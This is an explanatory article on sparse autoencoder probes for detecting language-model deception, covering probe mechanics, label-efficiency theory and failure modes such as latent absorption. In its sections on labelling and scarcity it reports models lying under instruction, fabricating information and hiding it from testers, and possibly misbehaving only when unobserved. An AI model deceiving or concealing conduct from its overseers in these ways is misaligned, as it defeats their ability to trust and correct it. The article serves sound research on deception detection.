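# Sparse autoencoder features and the amount of labelled data needed to detect deception

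## What is a sparse autoencoder probe, and why are labelled examples of deception scarce?

A sparse autoencoder probe is a classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether the text it is processing has some property, for example whether an email is spam or the model's own reply is a lie. The probe takes as input a short list of features that a second network, the sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the model's raw internal numbers, which an ordinary probe uses directly. The sparse autoencoder learned these features from unlabelled text.

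Researchers want probes for deception because a model that deceives well leaves little evidence of it in its output. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and verified examples of a model deceiving someone are scarce. If features learned without labels capture some of what a probe would otherwise have to learn from labelled examples, a probe built on those features might need fewer of them.

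### Activations and the dense probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a family of openly available models. The nine-billion-parameter version, Gemma-2-9B, has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation vector, so it computes 4,200 vectors for a hundred-token email.

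A simple probe needs one vector per text. The usual choice is to fix a layer and take the vector at the last token, since by then the model has processed everything that came before. The alternative is pooling, which combines the values from all the tokens, for example by taking their average or their maximum. Either way the text becomes a single vector x, and a dense probe is usually a logistic regression on x:

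p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each activation dimension, w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and p(x) is the estimated probability that the text is a positive example, such as a lie. Training adjusts w and b to make p(x) high on positive examples and low on negative ones. It usually includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, known as L2 regularisation, which keeps the weights small.

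The word "dense" refers to the input, in which nearly all of the 3,584 numbers are non-zero on every text. Few of these numbers mean much alone. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation, which is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by writing each feature as a combination of many numbers. Each number therefore contributes to many features.

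### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo that packing. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned vectors. Each entry of z is a latent with its own direction in activation space (a column of W_dec). The decoder rebuilds x by adding up these directions, each scaled by its entry in z. The function φ makes most entries of z exactly zero. In the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), every latent has a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. A latent "fires" on a token when its value there is positive.

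Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero latents)

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term adds a penalty of λ for every latent that fires. Without a penalty like this, a network with more latents than input dimensions could copy its input without separating it into distinct features. Older SAEs penalize the sum of the latents' values instead of the number that fire, for much the same purpose.

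An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that fire on a token. A common SAE for Gemma-2-9B has a width of 16,384, or between four and five latents for every activation dimension. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) uses the layer 20 version, which has an L0 of 408, so about 2.5 percent of its latents fire on a typical token. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs of this width on four billion tokens of ordinary, unlabelled text.

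Some latents line up with recognisable concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a wider SAE for the same model and found that its best single latent for telling male from female historical figures was one that fires on references to women. But the training objective contains no term for gender, deception or any other concept. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" to distinguish the directions an SAE learns from the features that researchers suppose the language model uses. Researchers therefore have to check whether any latent tracks deception.

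### The standard recipe

To turn latents into a classifier, Kantamneni and colleagues use a procedure that others have since adopted:

1. Run each labelled text through the language model, take the activation vector at the chosen layer and token, and pass it through the SAE encoder. Each text is now a vector of, say, 16,384 latents, most of them zero.
2. For each latent, compute its mean over the positive examples and its mean over the negative examples, and take the absolute difference.
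3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences and discard the rest.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those k latents, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (L1 regularisation). Unlike the L2 penalty, this one tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

For example, suppose one latent has activations of 4, 5 and 3 on three lies and 0, 0 and 1 on three honest replies. Its means are 4 and 0.33, a difference of 3.67. Another latent has activations of 9, 0 and 0 on the same lies and 0, 8 and 0 on the same honest replies. It fires more strongly when it fires, but its means are 3 and 2.67, a difference of only 0.33. The probe ranks latents by this difference, so with k = 1 it keeps only the first, steadier latent.

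The labels do double duty here. They decide which latents survive, and then they set the weights on the survivors.

The value of k varies widely. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use 16 latents for interpretable probes and 128 for performance, while Tyagi and Heimersheim use 1,024. With k = 1, the classifier is a single latent and a cut-off. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still uses the same general recipe. It tests its proposed SAE training methods on 113 classification tasks, using the last token, one to five selected latents and L1-regularised logistic regression.

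### Scoring a probe, and what it prefers

Most of the experiments compare probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on the cut-off between "lie" and "honest", but deploying a probe requires choosing one.

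The case for SAE probes rests instead on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well. When labels are few, many rules fit equally well. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, and with only twenty training examples, infinitely many settings of those weights separate the two classes perfectly. The data can't determine which setting the probe ends up with, so the result depends on the method's inductive bias.

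Suppose a probe has only two inputs, which are (2, 1) for every lie in the training set and (0, 0) for every honest reply. Either input is enough to separate the classes, and so is a combination of both. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty spreads its weight over the two inputs in the ratio 2 to 1. With an L1 penalty, it puts all the weight on the first input, because that reaches a given score with the smallest total weight. The two probes agree on every training example, but they disagree on a new text with inputs (0, 1). The L2 probe rates it as more lie-like than the honest replies, while the L1 probe rates it the same as them. The training data are not enough to determine which probe is right.

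An SAE probe considers only rules that use a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that this restriction would help most in difficult conditions, such as when data is scarce, because latents that match concepts should make the probe more likely to learn rules about concepts.

### Why a label for deception needs evidence of belief

A person can usually label an email as spam by reading it, but reading a model's answer is often not enough to label it as deceptive. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The answer is false, but it is a lie only if the model had the right answer and gave another one. A model that had mislearned the fact would produce the same words.

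So the label needs evidence of what the model believes, which is hard to establish for a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a pragmatic view on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence. First, the conversation itself may show what the model believes, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model then tells the user that the test passed. Second, the researcher can remove the pressure to lie, change as little else as possible, and see whether the model now gives the other answer. Third, the model may have been trained on a task it could not have done well without learning the fact.

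Many datasets rely on comparing a model's answers to different prompts. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use lies from the Liars' Bench collection, where a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model then got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise keep only examples where the model has shown that it knows the answer, using MASK, an honesty benchmark that elicits the model's belief separately.

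These comparisons assume that changing the prompt doesn't change what the model believes, but it may. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim should be labelled honest, even though it looks like a lie.

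Intent is harder to judge. In another of their cases, a user says that the right answer to a virology question will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then volunteered that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that meant to deceive would be unlikely to do. Role-play also makes intent unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one scenario about a security breach as if writing fiction, narrating gestures and a racing pulse, and it is far from clear that it was trying to deceive anyone in the exchange.

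Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by ignoring intent and labelling only statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues consider the same approach and agree that such examples are easier to produce, but researchers must still establish what the model believes. A model's written reasoning sometimes contains an explicit plan to deceive, which makes the label unambiguous. But if researchers rely on written plans, they label every deception without one as honest, and a probe may learn to recognise the planning language instead of the deception.

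### Few labels and staged labels

Real cases of deception exist, but they surface a few at a time, and someone has to investigate each one. In September 2026, for example, Moon reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI had disclosed further examples of models fabricating information and hiding it from testers. Tyagi and Heimersheim give two reasons why verified misbehaviour might stay rare even as models become more capable: training may remove most of it, or a model may misbehave only when it expects to escape notice. They want to prepare for the second situation. In both situations, there are many honest examples but few deceptive ones.

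Researchers have mostly responded by staging deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a typical method, which places each of about 200 factual statements after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person" and again after "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The instruction determines the label, so the labelled examples take almost no effort to produce.

Examples of deception are much harder to collect when the model isn't told to deceive. For *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) wrote scenarios that gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a reason to deceive but left the choice to the model. A second model rated the replies for fabrication on a scale from 0 to 100. The replies scored 6.2, compared with 92.8 when the prompt told the model to fabricate. Omission was easier to elicit, scoring 49.7 without an instruction and 80.2 with one. Luikham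 also planned to study distortion, but had difficulty getting the model to produce any. The labels are also weaker here because they come from the judge model, which agreed with a human rater on 85 percent of fabrication ratings and 82 percent of omission ratings.

Labelled examples of staged deception have become plentiful. Hollinsworth and colleagues released the FIBS dataset of 163,016 labelled transcripts, and they estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a question added, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a reply that is either true or false. In nearly all of them, the conversation shows whether the reply is false, so the same labels work for any competent model. This much data allowed the researchers to train a small transformer as a probe, which builds in few assumptions about how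 activations represent a concept. They also describe the dataset as "largely artificial" and note that models rarely deceive spontaneously.

"Scarcity" can therefore mean two things. An investigator may have too few labels, such as five confirmed lies from a deployed model, or plenty of labels for examples that may differ from the deception that matters, such as 100,000 instructed lies. The second problem is distribution shift, a difference in kind between the examples used to train a classifier and those it is used on. This difference can be large. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly barely distinguished spontaneous lies. A method that needs fewer labels helps with the first problem but does not by itself solve the second.

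For the shortage of labels, the claim about SAEs is easy to put to the test. Take one model, one layer and one set of n labelled texts. Train a dense probe and an SAE probe on the same n texts, score both on the same held-out texts, and subtract:

Δ(n) = AUC of the SAE probe − AUC of the dense probe

If SAE features reduce the number of labels needed, Δ(n) should be positive when n is small and shrink as n grows and the dense probe catches up. The comparison is the same for staged labels, except that the held-out texts contain a different kind of deception from the training texts, and n can be as large as we like.

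## Why might features learned without labels reduce the labels a classifier needs?

An SAE probe might need fewer labels because researchers can first train the SAE, with its thousands of latents, on unlabelled text, which costs almost nothing. If one of those latents fires when the model asserts something it believes to be false, researchers need labelled examples only to identify that latent, whereas for a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B they need them to fit 3,584 weights and a constant.

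In the best case, a handful of labels would be enough. Suppose one of an SAE's 16,384 latents fires on every lie, and each of the others fires on a random 2.5 percent of texts, roughly the firing rate of the Gemma-2-9B SAE described earlier. The chance that a given wrong latent fires on four lies in a row is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million. The chance that any of the 16,383 wrong latents does so is below one percent, so four confirmed lies would almost certainly be enough to identify the right one.

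Real latents don't fire at random. Four lies from one deployed system may share a topic, format and tone, and latents for each of these could fire on all four lies. Only honest examples with the same topic, format and tone can rule those latents out.

### Counting the candidates

A guarantee from learning theory holds however the latents are correlated. Let H be the set of rules a learner will consider. Here H has one rule for each latent, and that rule classifies a text as deceptive if the latent fires. Assume that one rule in H makes no mistakes, and that the learner picks any rule that fits all n labelled examples.

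The danger is that a bad rule fits them by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new texts. It gets each independent example right with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and all n of them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Since there are at most |H| bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a tolerable failure rate δ and solving for n gives:

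n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this many labels are enough for 95 percent confidence that the learned rule is wrong on at most 10 percent of new texts. For rows with more than one latent, the table counts only the choice of latents, not the weights fitted to them.

| What the labels must choose | ln\|H\| | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent out of 16,384 | 9.7 | 127 |
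| 1 latent out of 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 169 |
| 16 latents out of 16,384 | 124.6 | about 1,280 |
| 128 latents out of 16,384 | 745.2 | about 7,480 |
| 1,024 latents out of 16,384 | 3,826 | about 38,300 |
| 3,585 dense parameters, each either +1 or −1 | 2,485 | about 24,900 |

Making an SAE 64 times wider gives the classifier more latents to choose from but requires only 42 more labels, because the number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of the width. Increasing the number of latents in the rule has a larger effect, and choosing 16 takes ten times as many labels as choosing one.

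This formula doesn't strictly apply to the dense probe, because its 3,585 parameters can take any value, which makes H infinite. The last row gives a rough idea of the scale by allowing each parameter only two values.

These are all worst-case guarantees, and a learner may do well with far fewer labels. But the figure of 127 labels assumes that at least one latent makes no mistakes, so that the learner can discard any latent at its first error. If even the best latent makes some mistakes, the standard guarantee, a rule whose accuracy is within ten percentage points of the best latent's, requires about 2,680 labels. The labelled examples must also come from the same source as the texts on which the classifier will run, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a probe that learns from staged lies and then has to catch spontaneous ones. The theory gives a reason to expect a saving, but it doesn't guarantee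 that a classifier will work for an investigator who has only five confirmed lies, far fewer than even 127 labels.

### Why the choice of axes matters

Most probes are logistic regressions, for which Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved similar results. Ng considered problems with many input features, of which only a few, r, are relevant. With an L1 penalty, the number of labels that suffices grows with the logarithm of the total number of features, and at most polynomially in r. With an L2 penalty, the number of labels needed can grow at least in proportion to the total number of features, even when the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold.

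The explanation is that rotating the data affects L1 and L2 penalties differently. Each example is a point in a space with one axis per feature. If all the points, training and test examples alike, are rotated around the origin, logistic regression with an L2 penalty makes exactly the same predictions as before, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. The L2 penalty therefore doesn't favour a rule that follows one axis over a rule that points in some other direction. An L1 penalty does, because it uses the sum of the absolute weights, which rotation can change. The weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1, but after a rotation of 45 degrees they become about (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41.

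In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 method's error stayed low as the total number of features rose to 1,000, while the L2 method's error climbed towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. L1 also did better with three relevant features, and when every feature carried some information but most carried very little.

Switching a dense probe from an L2 to an L1 penalty wouldn't be enough to get this benefit, because there is no particular reason for deception to lie along one of the 3,584 axes of the activation vector. The argument also needs the SAE, which is supposed to provide axes that line up with concepts. The L1 penalty and the selection of k latents then bias the probe toward rules that follow those axes.

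Ng's lower bound also applies to the worst case, and many problems are easier. Support vector machines, another kind of classifier that doesn't favour particular axes, can learn well from inputs with very many dimensions. Ng explains that their performance depends on how wide the gap between the two classes is relative to the overall spread of the data. If a model's activations on lies are far from its activations on honest replies, a dense probe may need few labels too.

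### How the argument weakens as k grows

Using latents reduces the labels needed most when a single latent matches the target, and the reduction shrinks as the probe needs more latents. By the table's count, choosing 1,024 of 16,384 latents takes more labels than the crude version of the dense probe.

Yet experimenters have good reasons to use many latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted the SAE probe to perform well, so they used 1,024 latents in both their spam and honesty experiments. Earlier tests on more than a hundred datasets had found that probes perform better with more latents, though the gains taper off at around 512. But Kantamneni and colleagues kept a 16-latent probe alongside their 128-latent one, partly because a probe with fewer latents might overfit less.

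The argument can still hold when k is large. Tyagi and Heimersheim apply an L1 penalty to their 1,024 latents, on the hypothesis that only a few are relevant to a given concept. If so, Ng's result still applies, and the number of labels needed depends mainly on how many latents are relevant. But selecting 1,024 latents still leaves the probe with 1,025 free parameters, so when labels are few, many settings fit the data perfectly, as they do for a dense probe. The L1 penalty then determines which of these settings is chosen, and it will favour too few latents if deception is spread over hundreds of them.

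### Learning features from unrelated data

The idea of learning from unlabelled data to help a classifier is older than SAEs. In *Self-taught Learning* (2007), Raina, Battle and colleagues proposed learning features from images, sounds or documents downloaded at random from the internet, then using those features to classify a small labelled set. Earlier methods for combining labelled and unlabelled data usually assumed that the two were closely related, but in self-taught learning the unlabelled data can come from a different distribution and contain none of the classes in the task. Raina and colleagues learned the features with sparse coding, which represents each input as a combination of a few patterns from a learned set, much as an SAE does. The features significantly improved classification.

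Someone who wants to detect deception with an SAE trained on ordinary web text is in this situation. Work on self-taught learning showed that such data can help, but the benefit depends on how well the feature learner suits the data. Lee, Raina and colleagues noted in a follow-up, *Exponential Family Sparse Coding with Applications to Self-taught Learning*, that ordinary sparse coding performs poorly on binary or integer-valued data because it measures reconstruction error in a way that suits Gaussian noise.

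Later theory makes the conditions more precise. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, analysed a learner that first fits a model of hidden features to m unlabelled examples and then trains a predictor on n labelled ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound its excess error, compared with the best possible predictor, by:

√(C_features / m) + √(C_predictor / n)

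Each C measures the complexity of the set the learner chooses from at that stage. A learner with only the labelled data has to learn the features and the predictor together, and its bound is √(C_both / n). Pretraining helps when unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones and the predictor alone is much simpler than the combination. More labels shrink only the right-hand term of the sum, so they don't reduce the error from badly learned features. The theorem covers features learned by maximum likelihood. SAEs are trained differently, but they also learn features from unlabelled data, leaving only the predictor to be learned from labelled data.

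The result also requires that learning the distribution of the unlabelled data reveals the hidden features, up to changes that don't matter for the task. Ge and colleagues call this an informative condition, and they give a simple example in which it fails. Suppose the inputs form a round Gaussian cloud, and the hidden features are some unknown linear combination of them. The cloud looks the same from every direction, so no amount of unlabelled data reveals which combination matters.

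Ng's paper implies the same limit, because it classes as rotationally invariant any algorithm that begins by finding the principal or independent components of its inputs. Finding either kind of component is a standard way to learn new axes from data, so learning new axes is not enough to avoid the lower bound on every problem. The data must also have some structure that marks out the useful directions. An SAE relies on sparsity, meaning that each concept is present in a few texts and absent from most. If a model's deception leaves no such trace in ordinary text, nothing in the SAE's training favours giving it a latent.

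Other theorems give different conditions for saving labels. *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?* (Teng, Huang and He, 2021) discusses features learned by solving an invented task on unlabelled data, such as predicting one part of an input from another. These features reduce the number of labels needed if the two parts are independent once the label is known, but many more labels are needed if they aren't. Language would rarely meet this condition exactly, since the words of a reply remain related to each other even when we know whether it is a lie. Teng and colleagues also found that using labelled examples to refine the unlabelled data can make the final classifier worse. *A Modular Theory of Feature Learning* (2016) gives sufficient conditions that depend jointly on the data, the feature learner, the later classifier and the measure of error. On this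 view, we can't determine whether SAE features save labels by examining the SAE alone.

### The dense probe has a head start

Most of this theory compares learned features with raw data, such as pixels or words. A dense probe instead takes a language model's activations as input. These are themselves features learned without deception labels, because the model learns to compute them by predicting enormous amounts of unlabelled text. The dense probe therefore already benefits from the kind of reduction in labels needed that Raina and colleagues described.

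The specific claim for SAE probes is therefore that another round of unlabelled learning, on top of the language model's own training, further reduces the number of labels needed. The SAE can't add information about the text, because it computes every latent from the activation vector alone. It only re-expresses the information in that vector, and loses some of it. In Ge and colleagues' terms, the language model has already done most of the feature learning, and the SAE is meant to simplify the remaining predictor further, by reducing thousands of weights to a few.

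If deceptive and honest activations are far apart, a dense probe may need only a few labels to separate them, so an SAE may not reduce that number much. The SAE helps most when the deception signal is weak compared with everything else in the activations and a latent isolates it.

### Single neurons as an alternative

The argument applies to any set of candidate features, not only those from SAEs. The label count in the table depends only on the number of candidates and whether one of them matches the target. With 10,000 candidates of any kind, the same formula gives about 122 labels.

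A language model's neurons are candidate features that need no extra training. They are the hidden units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network in each layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes, each limited to at most k neurons, to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to a property, such as whether the text was Python code. In the early layers, the models more often represented a property, such as the phrase "social security", by a combination of neurons that each fired on many unrelated phrases.

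Gurnee and colleagues explain why individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than the individual numbers in the vector that passes from layer to layer, from which probes usually read. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values would change the computation. The vector between layers has no such preferred axes. As in Ng's argument, a preference for sparse rules helps only where the axes are meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues also argue for sparsity as an inductive bias, since a probe with few inputs has less capacity to memorise patterns that merely accompany the property of interest.

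Researchers turned to SAEs largely because so many neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Several studies in 2026 reconsidered whether neurons themselves could serve as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and proposed that neurons are a network's basic interpretable units, so there is usually no need to train a second network to untangle them. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

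A probe, though, reads whether a neuron is active, so it needs neurons that are consistent in what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with a consistent output can still fire in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A detector for hacking tools built on that neuron alone would also respond to questions about the Bible.

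Researchers also disagree about how sparse neurons are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because a larger model may need more neurons to track more concepts at once, even if each concept uses only a few.

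If an SAE probe beats a dense probe when labels are few, the cause might be the SAE's learned features or sparsity in general. Training a k-sparse probe on neurons with the same labels would help distinguish the two.

### The hypothesis before the tests

Two groups stated versions of this argument and then tested them on a large scale. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE latents to provide "a useful inductive bias" in four difficult conditions: scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test texts. They trained on k selected latents rather than all of them because they also hypothesized that a few latents encode the concept they wanted to detect. They expected little benefit when data was plentiful and balanced, since a dense probe could then learn the right rule from the labels.

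Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted that, given sufficiently good SAEs, a sparse probe would be "less likely to overfit to minor spurious correlations" than a dense one. They had 4,046 training examples of harmful and harmless requests, so labels weren't scarce. They expected the SAE probe to do better on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but not on requests like those in the training set. Their hypothesis is therefore more relevant to the problem of staged labels than to the problem of few labels, which the scarce-data condition of Kantamneni and colleagues concerns.

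Both predictions mostly failed, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues afterwards re-examined the assumption behind their own prediction. They had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that the SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. The concept may not be that simple, or the SAE may not have learned its components cleanly. They also pointed out that, even with a perfect SAE, a misleading pattern in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the two classes, can be a concept with its own latent. In that case, a preference for rules with few latents does not favour harmful intent over punctuation.

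## What can cancel the saving when examples are few?

The case for SAE probes depends on four conditions. Deception must correspond to one or a few latents. A handful of labelled examples must be enough to find those latents among thousands of others. The SAE must keep the information that separates lies from honest replies, and a dense probe must need many more examples to learn the same distinction. Each condition can fail, and researchers have studied most of these failures, sometimes using artificial data built from known features so they can check what an SAE has found.

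### Latents that fit by luck

Suppose an investigator looks for latents that fire on every confirmed lie and on no honest reply. A latent unrelated to deception can pass this test by luck. If it fires on a fraction p of texts, it passes with probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, where a is the number of lies and b is the number of honest replies. With W unrelated latents, the expected number that pass is:

W · pᵃ · (1 − p)ᵇ

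For an SAE with 16,384 latents, this gives:

| Lies | Honest replies | p = 2.5% | p = 10% | p = 40% | Highest at any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 133 | 944 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 5 | under 0.001 | 0.1 | 13 | 16 |
| 1 | 340 | 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 340 | 0.002 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.08 |

With two examples of each kind and a firing rate of 2.5 percent, the right latent is one of about eleven that fit the labels perfectly, so it can't be identified from the labels alone. With five examples of each kind, this problem nearly disappears, even at a firing rate of 10 percent.

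Honest examples are easy to collect, and adding them greatly reduces the number of latents that match the labels by chance. Tyagi and Heimersheim had 340 for their honesty experiment. With that many honest examples and two lies, the expected number of chance matches is below 0.1 at any firing rate, but with only one lie it can still be about 18 if the latents fire on roughly 0.3 percent of texts.

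The formula assumes that unrelated latents fire independently of the labels, which is false when the confirmed lies share a topic or format. It also assumes that all latents fire equally often, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that two common types of SAE contain latents that fire on a large share of tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. If 1 percent of the 16,384 latents fired on half of all texts, about ten of those alone would pass the test with two examples of each kind.

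Pooling over the tokens in a reply raises p, the chance that a latent fires on an example. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on 2.5 percent of tokens would fire somewhere in a twenty-token reply about 40 percent of the time. Real firings cluster, so the true figure is lower. But in the 40 percent column, 13 unrelated latents would pass even with five examples of each kind.

The test is also too strict in practice, because the right latent may miss some lies. If latents fire on 10 percent of replies and the test uses five lies and five honest replies, allowing a latent to miss one lie raises the expected number that pass by chance from 0.1 to about 4.5.

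The standard recipe doesn't apply this test. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that its ranking by difference in means can favour a latent with large values over one that separates the classes better. Suppose one latent has values of 60 and 0 on two lies, another has 20 and 20, and both are zero on every honest reply. The recipe ranks the first latent higher, even though it doesn't fire on the second lie. If firing on either lie is enough, even 340 honest replies can leave about 35 lucky latents instead of 0.08. Tyagi and Heimersheim cite earlier evidence that adjusting for each latent's typical size improves probes with fewer than 32 latents. They kept 1,024 latents, so they didn't make this adjustment.

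### Splitting and absorption

If an SAE has no latent for a concept, more labels won't help an investigator find one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an easily labelled concept, the first letter of a word, and found that SAEs often divide such a concept between latents in inconvenient ways.

The milder problem is splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several latents. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". A probe could use both latents but would have to find each one. If an SAE had separate latents for invented facts and concealed ones, five confirmed lies might leave the investigator with only two or three examples for finding each latent, which would make chance matches a much bigger problem.

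Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one latent seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positive cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) But this latent didn't fire on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with s" direction.

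This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" starts with "s", so both the "short" latent and the general "starts with s" latent should be active. But the SAE can reconstruct the activations just as well with only the "short" latent active if it adds the "starts with s" direction to that latent. Using one latent instead of two lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers let feature 1 fire only if feature 0 did, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on the directions of both features. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested,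 including hundreds of publicly available ones.

Deception has the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption, since every lie about a test result is also a lie. A general latent for lying could therefore miss the lies that have their own latent. A small sample may not reveal this gap. If the general latent misses 10 percent of lies, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that five random lies include none of the ones it misses.

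A concept may also be spread thinly over many latents. Suppose deception shifts each of 100 independent latents by 0.4 standard deviations. One latent then has an AUC of 0.61, 16 together reach 0.87, and all 100 reach 0.998. A dense probe can in principle use the whole combination as one direction, but an SAE probe has to select nearly all of the 100 latents to match it.

### Rare concepts may have no latent at all

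The training objective also suggests which concepts an SAE will leave out. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction q of tokens, where it adds a vector of length d to the activations, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for the concept, the average reconstruction error rises by q·d². With one, that error disappears, but the sparsity penalty rises by λ·q. The latent therefore reduces the training loss by:

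q · (d² − λ)

If d² is below λ, a latent for the concept increases the training loss, however common the concept is. If d² is above λ, the latent reduces the loss, but an SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favours the concepts that reduce the loss most. Among concepts of similar strength, those are the common ones. Deliberate deception by the model is probably rare in the ordinary text that researchers train SAEs on.

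Experiments where the true features are known show the same bias toward frequent ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

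Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has a latent for a particular concept, and good probing results may be weak evidence too. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, keeping some parts fixed at random values. They measured how well the best latent classified texts by properties such as profession, sentiment and language. In one comparison, an SAE with fixed random decoder directions reached 70 percent accuracy, the same as a fully trained SAE. An SAE with a fixed random encoder reached 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers' explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

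These latents also worked on new texts, so their correlation with the concept was real, unlike the lucky matches in the table above. But the SAE hadn't needed to learn a direction for the concept to produce that correlation. A latent that is right 70 percent of the time is also hard to identify from a few examples, because it will usually get some of them wrong.

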